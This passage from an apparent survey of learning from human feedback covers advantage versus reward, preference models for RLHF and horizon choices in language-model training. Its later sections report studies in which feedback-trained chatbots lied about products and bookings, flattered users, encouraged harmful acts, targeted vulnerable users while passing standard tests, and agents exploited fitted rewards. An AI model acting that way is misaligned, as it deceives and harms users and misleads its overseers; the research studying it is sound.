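| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to reward the move, while the others tended to punish it. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, but those trainers might have been tired. Here everyone judged the same move at the same point in the session, so fatigue cannot explain the difference.

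The advantage function predicts part of this pattern. Suppose that from the starting square the bad route is worth 2 to the trainer, the detour 6 and the best route 8. If the dog always takes the bad route, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4, which predicts praise. If the dog always takes the best route, the detour's advantage is 6 − 8 = −2, which predicts blame.

For a dog that already takes the detour, the advantage is 6 − 6 = 0, but participants gave this dog an average of −18.3, significantly below zero. The difference between the alright and good conditions was not significant. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the agent's earlier behaviour, but it does not show that people report an advantage. They may have expected the alright dog to improve and marked it down because it did not.

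### What this breaks in a fixed reward model

A reward model Ĥ(s, a) makes one prediction for each action in each state. If a trainer praises the detour while the agent performs poorly and punishes it once the agent has improved, the model must either average the two judgements or replace the older one with the newer. The average matches neither judgement, and it depends on how long the agent spent at each level of skill, which has nothing to do with how good the detour is.

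As an agent adopts a good action, the action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour shrinks to zero, so a trainer who bases feedback on that advantage will gradually stop praising it. A reward model trained on this feedback can then wrongly rate the action as worse than before.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure in a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they first taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the model's prediction for staying, so it lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

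The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at two that combined earlier lessons, such as going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. One of the researchers did the training and chose techniques to suit COACH, so the result shows what the algorithm can do but not how well it works for ordinary trainers.

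Reward models fitted to recorded feedback face the same difficulty. Ji and Chen found that ratings drifted, which may be an example, since the agents were improving while people rated them. The drift was less obvious in a bowling game, where sessions were shorter and the scene changed less. Their remedy is to compare only ratings given close together, which should help whether the drift comes from the agent's growing skill or a change in the trainer's standards.

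*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the point beyond human feedback. It argues that any signal defined relative to the learner's current competence, including many that programs generate for themselves, is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

### Where COACH's own assumption may fail

COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the trainer's feedback is on average equal to Q^π(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any quantity that depends on the state but not on the action. A generous trainer who adds the same amount to her feedback for every action in a state therefore does no harm. The effects of these additions cancel out on average, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. But the differences between her ratings must match the differences in the actions' long-term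 value under the agent's current policy.

To give such feedback, a trainer needs to know how the agent would behave after the action she is judging. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that she would have to look inside the agent to know this, and that in practice she can only estimate its policy from what it does. If the agent explores at random, she may mistake a random action for its usual behavior. If it has learned something it has not yet had a chance to show, she will compare its actions with an outdated estimate of its policy.

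Ho and colleagues found that people can make such estimates in a very simple case, where each dog repeated the same short task on nine tiles every day. While teaching the dog that improved from day to day, participants rated its ability and progress. Their ability ratings followed its true level closely, with an average correlation of 0.95, but the correlation for day-to-day improvement was only 0.44. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of interfaces for correcting agents, notes that researchers have paid much less attention to whether users can tell that their feedback has improved a policy.

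Even a trainer who knows the agent's ability may give feedback that doesn't match the advantage. After the dog had behaved perfectly for seven days, Ho and colleagues' participants still praised moves it now always made, although those moves had zero advantage. This praise does little harm under COACH, since an agent that always makes a move cannot become much more likely to make it, but it means that the conditions for the convergence result do not hold exactly.

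Feedback can also depend on what the trainer thinks the learner knows. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, asked 243 people to guide a learner to one object among 64 that differed in six features, such as shape and colour. The target was worth 100 points and every other object was worth 1. The learner's choices were scripted, and the first three were the same for everyone. The first matched none of the target's features, the second matched its shape, and the third matched its shape and colour.

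The fourth choice always matched the target on two features, but which two varied between participants. On a scale from −2 to 2, its average rating was −0.27 if the learner had kept the correct shape, −0.93 if it had kept only the correct colour, and −1.32 if it had dropped both and found two new features. All three versions of the choice were worth the same number of points and were equally close to the target, so neither reward nor a simple measure of progress explains the different ratings. Sarin and Cushman suggest that teachers were trying to establish a shared understanding of what the learner had already got right before moving on. An agent that treated these ratings as advantages would conclude that one choice was much worse than another of equal value.

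COACH's method of handling delayed feedback can bring back some of the problems with loops. The robot kept a fading record of its recent actions, so that one key press could affect several of them. An action's weight in this record halved in about half a second for ordinary rewards and punishments, but took nearly four minutes to halve for a special reward of 4. The longer record helps a trainer reward a whole sequence at once, but it also strengthens any detours or steps in the wrong direction that the robot took.

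### Using labels on recorded behaviour

A designer can avoid some of these problems by having people judge recordings instead of a learner whose behaviour is changing. Poole and Lee (2026) did this in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* for imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy recorded behaviour. Their recordings mixed good and bad demonstrations, and labelling a step good or bad changed how strongly the agent copied it.

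When an action is labelled bad, the method divides its probability by a number β greater than 1. When an action is labelled good, it divides the probabilities of all the other actions by β. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and trains the agent towards these targets. Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and β is 2. A bad label on the first action reduces its target probability to 33%, while a good label raises it to 67%. This is the same calculation as a Bayesian update in which each label changes the odds by a factor of β, so the method is closely related to policy shaping.

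Poole and Lee tested the method on a navigation task and three simulated robots that had to move below a speed limit. Adding the labels reduced violations of the intended behaviour by up to 98% compared with imitation alone. The method also did better than two alternatives that used the same labels, one as reward and the other to decide which of two stretches of behaviour was better.

This supports using feedback to change the policy directly, but the alternatives differed in their learning algorithms as well as in how they interpreted the labels. In the navigation task, the human labels came from a single evaluator. For the robots, a program produced the labels from the same violations that Poole and Lee used to score the results. Real trainers could not match such labels.

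Because the evaluator watched recordings, her labels could not depend on the learner's current skill. She also could not respond to mistakes the learner made only after training, in situations the recordings did not contain.

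## Learning from comparisons between behaviours

A trainer can watch two short recordings and say which shows the better behaviour, instead of labelling the steps of a single recording. RLHF usually uses judgements of this kind. The trainer never has to decide how much reward a step deserves, so she cannot be too generous with praise. But the agent still needs a reward for every step, and the designer has to make an assumption about how the trainer's choice between two recordings depends on those rewards.

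### Fitting a reward model to choices

The program starts with a reward model r̂(s, a), often a neural network, which gives a number for each step of a clip. In the standard method, the program adds up these numbers for each clip. If the totals are S₁ and S₂, it assumes that the trainer chooses clip 1 with probability

P(clip 1) = 1 / [1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)]

This is the logistic formula, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model when they apply it to comparisons. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. The trainer can therefore pick the worse clip, and is more likely to do so when the totals are close.

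The program then adjusts the reward model to make the trainer's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, summed over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(clip 1) + μ₂ log P(clip 2)]

If the trainer chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If she chose clip 2, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1, and if she had no preference, both are ½. A choice the model gave a 98% probability adds 0.02 to the loss, while one it gave 2% adds 4.02. When the loss stops falling, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent to maximise the fitted reward. Christiano and colleagues popularised this method in 2017. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formula and loss, but also asks trainers for the reasons behind their choices and has the model predict those reasons.

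If two clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both totals by the same amount and leaves the probability of choosing either clip unchanged. The trainer's choices therefore carry no information about the overall level of reward, which can determine whether an agent tries to finish an episodic task. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid in which the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. A reward of +1 per step fits the same choices equally well, but an agent that maximises it will avoid the goal forever. They report that the standard method failed catastrophically in their own episodic grids until they dealt with this problem. When trainers give reward by pressing keys, by contrast, a generous trainer raises its overall level.

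### What people compare

The sum of rewards inside a clip is its partial return. A trainer who judges by partial return ignores where the clip starts and what is likely to happen after it ends. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, which measures how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps of the clip. V\*(s) is the return that the best policy would earn from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and following the best policy after that. Each term is the return that an action gives away, so it is 0 for the best action and positive for any other. When actions have no chance outcomes and γ = 1, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel out, leaving

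regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

The probability of choosing clip 1 again follows the logistic formula, with regret₂ − regret₁ as the lead.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips from a task in which each step gives a reward of −1. The corridor gives the same numbers if the robot starts three steps from the woman and takes two steps towards her in one clip and two steps away in the other.

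| Clip | Partial return | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards her | −2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −2 | −3 | −5 | 4 |

Under the partial return account, the woman is equally likely to choose either clip. Under the regret account, she chooses the steps towards her 98% of the time. In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second clip's return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

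The accounts also differ when luck is involved. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but its regret is positive because buying the ticket was a bad decision. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a third possibility, in which people judge by the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus V\*(end) minus V\*(start). A trainer who judged this way would approve of buying the winning ticket. When outcomes don't depend on chance, this quantity is regret with the sign reversed.

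Knox and colleagues also argue that choices based on regret would be more informative than choices based on partial return. For example, suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble wins some amount half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. A trainer who judges by partial return and never makes mistakes prefers a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss, whether the win is 9 or 11, so her choices cannot reveal whether the agent should gamble. A trainer who judges by regret prefers the gamble exactly when the win is above 10, even in a clip where the gamble loses.

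More generally, they prove that an unlimited number of regret-based choices, covering every pair of clips, always reveals which policies are best. Choices based on partial return can fail in any of three cases: when trainers make no errors, when runs of the task can differ in length, or when each clip is a single step. A single-step clip has no later reward to discount, so the choices are the same for every discount factor.

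### Evidence that people judge by regret

To test which account describes real people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van received a reward of 50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the run. Ordinary moves gave −1 or −2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

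The average loss was 0.57 per choice for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret describes people's choices better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. A more direct test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), so they were clearly considering more than the rewards inside the clip.

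The advantage carried over to the learned behaviour when data were scarce. With sets of about 18 to 90 choices, reward models fitted on the regret assumption led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted on partial return. With about 180 or more choices, both methods always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret version usually scored slightly higher. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial return method. Without those pairs, it did worse than driving at random.

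The experiment is still a favourable setting for regret in one respect, because participants had learned exactly what everything in the game was worth. A trainer who judges by regret must recognise the best behaviour, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people can do this less well in unfamiliar tasks. They did, however, make the grid difficult enough that the best route was often hard to see. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training people differently, or in some cases just changing the question, can change which account fits their choices. The 2022 result may therefore depend partly on how the experimenters asked the question.

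Regret is also harder to use. Whenever the program changes the reward model, the best policy may change, and so may every V\* and Q\* in the formula. Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a set of policies prepared in advance. Their method was slower than fitting partial return, and its loss was unstable during training.

### Trainers with mistaken beliefs

A trainer who imagines what will happen after a clip may be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a grid in which a robot should reach a treasure quickly. Suppose the trainer wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid at the left edge reappears on the right, near the treasure. She will then prefer a clip that ends at the left edge. If the agent correctly models the edge as a dead end and interprets her choice as a judgement of regret, it can explain that choice only by inferring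 a large reward for moving left there.

They propose that people judge by bootstrapped return,

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

where V is the trainer's own estimate of the reward to come after the last state s_T, and may be wrong. The program fits r and V together, so the mistaken belief about the left edge can go into V and leave r correct. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if a reward function can express what the trainer wants and if she judges each clip by the future she imagines following it. They tested it on a five-by-five grid with two simulated trainers, who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. The program recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to reduce the error to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in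 the same state, because the two estimates of the future then cancelled out.

The table gives their conclusions about which methods recover what the trainer wants, given unlimited data and an agent that knows how its actions change the world.

| How the trainer judges | Fitted as partial return | Fitted as regret | Fitted as bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
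| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Marklund and Van Roy argue mathematically, with support from simulations, that bootstrapped return is the most robust of the three assumptions, but they did not test it on people. Bootstrapped return would fit the delivery results fairly naturally, since people there also cared about where a clip ended.

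More recent work still looks for a model between partial return and regret. *SP3O* (2026) argues that partial return leaves out the value of the last state and action, and that regret requires evaluators to know or estimate the advantage of every action. Its own preference model requires them to know less than regret does. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models, on the grounds that people judge an unfinished piece of behaviour by imagining how it would plausibly turn out.

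A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by showing complete runs. When nothing depends on chance, partial return and regret predict the same choices between two runs that start in the same state and reach an end. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete runs for its simulated comparisons, partly because labelling shorter clips by partial return would not match human judgement. But when the runs are long, it is harder to tell which steps were responsible for the choice.

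### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Most RLHF systems assume that people judge behaviours by partial return, although the evidence favours regret. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a system learns if its trainers judge by regret.

The fitting program needs only some function g(s, a) whose sums over the clips predict the trainer's choices. If she judges by partial return, the function that does this is the reward. If she judges by regret, it is the optimal advantage,

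A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

which is the regret of a single step with the sign reversed. The data, the formula and the loss are the same in both cases, so the program cannot tell that it has fitted an advantage. A designer who believes in partial return will then give it to the agent as a reward and have the agent add it up over time.

Treating an exact optimal advantage as reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because its highest value in every state is 0. Knox and colleagues prove that if a reward function has this property, its best policies are exactly those that always take an action with the highest immediate reward. When the reward is the advantage, those actions are the best ones for the task. Adding up praise in a similar way made agents pace and loop, but praise doesn't have a highest value of 0 in every state.

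The proof takes three steps. No reward is above 0, so no return can be above 0. Every state offers an action with a reward of 0, so the agent can always achieve a return of 0. The value of every state is therefore exactly 0, and

Q(s, a) = g(s, a) + γ × 0 = g(s, a)

The discount factor multiplies a value that is always 0, so it doesn't affect which action is best, and a myopic agent will behave the same way as a far-sighted one.

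In the corridor where each step has a reward of −1, a step towards the woman has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2, made up of −1 for the wasted step and −1 for the step needed to undo it. The advantages therefore add up to −2 for every round trip of pacing and to 0 for walking to her. In effect, a trainer who compares clips by regret provides potential-based shaping without intending to, with the true value of each state as the potential.

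In this case, the agent does not need to look ahead. It can take the action with the highest g in each state, as TAMER does with predicted praise. Training it to maximise future reward would needlessly use time and computing, because the best action can already be found from the trainer's judgements.

### How estimation errors bring back loops

A program that learns from a limited number of choices will only approximate the advantage, and the highest value in each state will not be exactly 0. Part of the error is a constant added to every value, which choices between equally long clips cannot reveal. In the corridor, a function that gives 1.5 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back predicts these choices as well as the correct values of 0 and −2. But a round trip then earns 1, so an undiscounted agent will pace forever. If the program instead learns −1 and −3, every step is a loss and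 the agent does best by ending the session as soon as possible, which could lead it into a nearby pit. An agent that just picks the highest number in each state avoids both problems, because a step forward still beats a step back by 2.

Knox and colleagues recommend letting clips run on after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. A three-step clip that reaches the goal on its first step then contains one unknown number and two zeros. Adding a constant to the unknown numbers changes this clip's total less than that of a clip with three ordinary steps, so the overall level can be inferred from the choices. In 30 random grids, adding the extra steps brought the highest value in each state much closer to 0, but not to 0. Without them, agents that treated the fitted function as reward performed poorly.

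A designer could also subtract the highest value in each state from all the values in that state, so that the highest becomes exactly 0. In 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the far-sighted agent and the one that took the highest-valued action. Knox and colleagues advise against it in practice, because it could change which policy is best if people had actually judged by partial return.

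To find out when the remaining errors matter, they compared these two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs, which covered the 90 grids, three numbers of comparisons (10, 100 and 1,000), two clip lengths, and simulated trainers with and without random errors. In each run, they looked for the loop with the highest total under the fitted function. If that total is positive, the loop is a positive circuit and a far-sighted agent never finishes. If it is negative, the agent heads for an ending, because its total would fall without limit if it went on forever. A bias towards positive totals does harm in tasks that should end and helps in tasks that should continue, and a bias towards negative totals does the opposite.

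The two agents performed differently in only 75 of the 1,080 runs, and the best loop correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. The loop's total therefore predicts very well which agent will do better when they differ. But while a program can check every loop in a grid of at most ten squares, it can't do so in most useful tasks, and Knox and colleagues do not know what makes the total positive or negative. The low rate of differences is also specific to these grids, and is little evidence of how often either agent did well.

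Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking an advantage for a reward is "not ruinous" when averaged over many runs, which may explain why RLHF works as well as it does. In a separate test on 100 grids, agents even learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward, because the advantage immediately indicates whether an action was good. Knox and colleagues also warn against relying on the partial return assumption, since it often gives the agent an arbitrary bias for or against finishing.

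### Means treated as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about a similar mistake. In their example, an assistant sees a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. If she eats vegetables only for her health, and the assistant keeps serving them instead of looking for healthier ice cream, it has mistaken a means for an end. Comparisons can cause this mistake because people often choose something for what it will lead to.

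In their analysis, r(s) is the reward for being in state s and covers only what the trainer wants for its own sake. They judge policies by average reward per step in a task that never ends. V\*(s) is the value of the state under the best policy: the total reward the agent can expect from there, counting each reward relative to that policy's long-run average. A fitted reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

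c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V\*(s)

for some positive c, any k, and a β above 0 and no greater than 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the agent receives the value of each state as if it were reward. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift r̂, which does not change how it ranks policies.

Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the terminal goal gives a large reward M. The agent can stay or move:

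- In the common state, moving leads to the instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.
- From the instrumental goal, moving always leads to the terminal goal.
- From the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state.
- Staying keeps the agent in the common state or at the instrumental goal.

Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one step at the instrumental goal, and one step at the terminal goal. It earns an average of (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12, per step, which is the best possible. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

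The values follow from these numbers. On each step spent trying to leave the common state, the agent earns 1.12 less than the average. It needs 15 such steps, so the instrumental goal is worth 16.76 more than the common state (15 × 1.12, calculated before rounding). The terminal goal is worth another 2.12, because to get there the agent loses 1 and spends one more step, which adds 1.12. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.76 and the terminal goal 18.88. The table shows what the agent would earn per step according to r̂ when these values are mixed into the reward.

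| Degree of conflation β | r̂ at the instrumental goal | r̂ at the terminal goal | Average r̂ if it keeps moving | Average r̂ if it stays at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 19.78 | 1.31 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 |

Once β exceeds about 0.13, the agent switches to waiting forever at the instrumental goal, even though the reward r̂ is still highest at the terminal goal. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a β of just over 0.002 is enough to cause this switch.

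Marklund and colleagues prove this for the three-state example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises r̂ earns the worst possible average, −1. Their proof shows that ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² suffice.

A second theorem shows how comparisons can produce conflation. Suppose a trainer judges by bootstrapped return and compares two single steps from the same state, and that the comparisons link all the states together. The reward of the shared starting state cancels out, so her choice depends only on the values of the two states the agent reaches. A program that assumes partial return fits the choice using the rewards of those two states instead. With unlimited data, the fitted reward equals the trainer's value function plus a constant. If her values are correct, β is 1. In the three-state example, this leads to the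 worst possible outcome for any ε below 1 if M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 when ε = 1/15.

Marklund and colleagues expect similar harm in other tasks that meet two conditions:

- Some states give high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

They give a real case from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned several Atari games from fitted reward models. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and finishing the level ended the game. The reward model rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist that learns to reward small signs of progress. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist could get more reward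 by repeating the early exercises than by completing the treatment.

The theorems about bad outcomes apply only to the three-state example, and no general version has been found yet. Marklund and colleagues also say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, where a fitted reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V\*. With longer clips, the standard method recovers some blend of reward and value rather than pure value. They ran no experiments, so we don't know how often this happens in practice.

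### When future value helps and when it does harm

Both papers study agents that receive a judgement about the future as if it were reward. The outcomes differ because an advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent is leaving. At the instrumental goal in the three-state example, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying has one of −2.12. An agent that maximises the advantage loses 2.12 for every step it waits there, so it moves on. If the agent instead receives the value of the state it reaches, moving on earns 18.88 and staying earns 16.76. The gap is again 2.12, but now the agent gets a large reward for waiting.

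This difference can come from the program rather than the trainer. If two clips start in the same state and nothing depends on chance, regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choices, because the value of the starting state cancels out. Comparisons of single steps from the same state show only the differences between actions there, so an advantage function and a value function fit them equally well. In both cases, what the program learns depends on the form of its reward model and the clips it shows.

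The reward model that Marklund and colleagues analyse assigns one number to each state, so it cannot represent an advantage. Moving from the common state to the instrumental goal is right and staying at the instrumental goal is a mistake, but both lead to the same state and so get the same reward. A model that also takes the action as input can distinguish them. If people judge by regret, comparing clips that start in different states also helps, because it shows how actions in one state compare with those in another. Knox and colleagues' simulated comparisons were of this kind.

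A shorter horizon offers more protection than either paper emphasises. Suppose an agent in the three-state example ignores the future and takes whichever action leads to the higher immediate r̂. At the instrumental goal, it moves on to the terminal goal at every degree of conflation, since the terminal goal always has the higher reward. In the common state, it tries to leave as long as β is above about 0.06. Below that, r̂ at the instrumental goal is negative and the agent stays. A myopic agent therefore needs some value mixed into the reward, although the same mixing can make a far-sighted agent behave badly. The same was true of praise in the grid worlds.

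Treating the task as continuing is less reliable here than it was with praise. The three-state task already never ends, but the agent needs 15 steps on average to get back to the instrumental goal, whereas the robot in the corridor could start collecting reward again as soon as it returned to its starting place. At β = 1, the full circuit yields less reward per step (2.10) than waiting does (16.76).

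A model fitted to real choices will probably be neither an exact advantage, which is safe at any discount factor, nor pure value, which can be disastrous for a far-sighted agent. Marklund and colleagues read the earlier results as showing that agents trained on an approximate advantage do poorly in episodic tasks. Knox and colleagues stress that mistaking advantage for reward does less harm than one would expect, but add that it often biases the agent for or against finishing, even when clips run past the end of an episode. Both readings rest on simulated trainers and very small tasks. A designer who wants to use a fitted model with a far-sighted agent can at least check whether the reward for the best action in each state is close to zero, and whether the agent can earn more by waiting near the goal than by reaching it.

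## Training language models on one reply or on whole conversations

Developers who train language models with RLHF also choose a horizon, although they rarely present it as a choice. In OpenAI's 2022 method for training InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, raters compared alternative replies to the same prompt, and a reward model fitted to their choices scored each new reply on its own. The user's next message had no effect on that score, even if it showed that the reply had been useless.

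A conversation is a sequential task in which each reply is an action and the user's next message brings the next state. Scoring each reply by itself therefore amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0 across turns, as TAMER did across the moves of a game.

### Turns and tokens

Each reply is also a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a language model chooses each token based on those before it. In the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model gives 0 for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole reply. The discount factor between tokens therefore has to be close to 1. Even at 0.9, the first token of a 200-token reply would receive less than a billionth of the score.

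Knox and colleagues write that people often confuse planning within a reply with planning across a conversation. A reply is one action from an enormous set, and writing it token by token is a practical way to search that set. The user does nothing until the reply is complete. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, add that a conversation also contains the user's messages, which the model does not control. A model can therefore plan hundreds of tokens ahead within a reply and still be fully myopic about the conversation.

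Knox and colleagues call setting γ = 0 across turns "an unexplained decision" in dialogue systems such as ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow. The raters' comparisons cannot justify this choice, because comparing single replies produces the same reward model for any value of γ.

They do justify this after the fact. If raters judge replies by regret, the program has fitted an optimal advantage, for which γ makes no difference. On this reading, the rater has already considered the rest of the conversation, so the language model's training does not need to account for it. Knox and Stone had a similar reason for using γ = 0 in TAMER.

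This works only if raters can predict from a reply how the conversation will continue and what the user will do with the answer. Even then, a designer can't safely add up the scores over a conversation, because the raters' choices don't determine the overall level of the scores. Suppose the reward model happens to give a typical good reply a score of 1. A chatbot that solves a problem in two replies would get a total of 2, while one that spreads the same help over six would get 6. With γ near 1, the chatbot would have the same incentive to prolong the conversation as the robot had to pace the corridor.

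### Answers that please now and fail later

The reply a rater is judging can itself make her prediction wrong. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A simulated shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one of three products or nothing. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the shopper has to ask about them. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that does not meet the requirement. If the product meets it, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, her utility is 0.8 if she pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product is $400.

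Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the chatbots. A larger model played the shopper and supplied the ratings. When the shopper rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the shopper's true utility fell, dropping below zero in the main experiment. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues also tested an alternative they call hindsight simulation, in which a program simulated the purchase and its outcome before asking the shopper for a rating. With this method, satisfaction and utility both rose during training.

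They also had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways. The participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
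| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 64% | 23% |

The differences in the last three rows are highly significant (p < 0.0001). The first row shows almost no difference, so a designer who collected ratings only at that point would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

Liang and colleagues attribute the result to the source of the prediction. Right after a conversation, the rater's expectations depend on what the chatbot has just told her, so the chatbot can get a better rating by raising them. A simulated outcome can come from a model that is not given the chatbot's claims. That model's predictions may be wrong, but the chatbot cannot make them more favorable by exaggerating.

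The shopping task suits this remedy because whether the advice was good depends on one fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. A language model provided the ratings used in training, and people tested only the finished chatbots.

A commercial system had a similar problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

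OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

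The training signal and the user test both relied on what people liked in the moment, so the test was poorly suited to catching the fault. The episode is weaker evidence about horizons than the shopping experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

### Influencing the person who gives the feedback

A model can also get better ratings by changing what the user believes or does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model towards those with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones. The table shows what the model learned in four situations.

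| Situation | Length in turns | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | 1 | Encourages the user |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | 2 | Says the booking succeeded, or talks the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | 2 | Leaves out the drawbacks, so the user is more likely to go ahead |
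| A user asks a political question | 1 | Agrees with the user's views, however extreme |

In a further experiment with the therapy-style chats, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change, because these tests measure behaviour across all kinds of prompts.

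Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy-style chats, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

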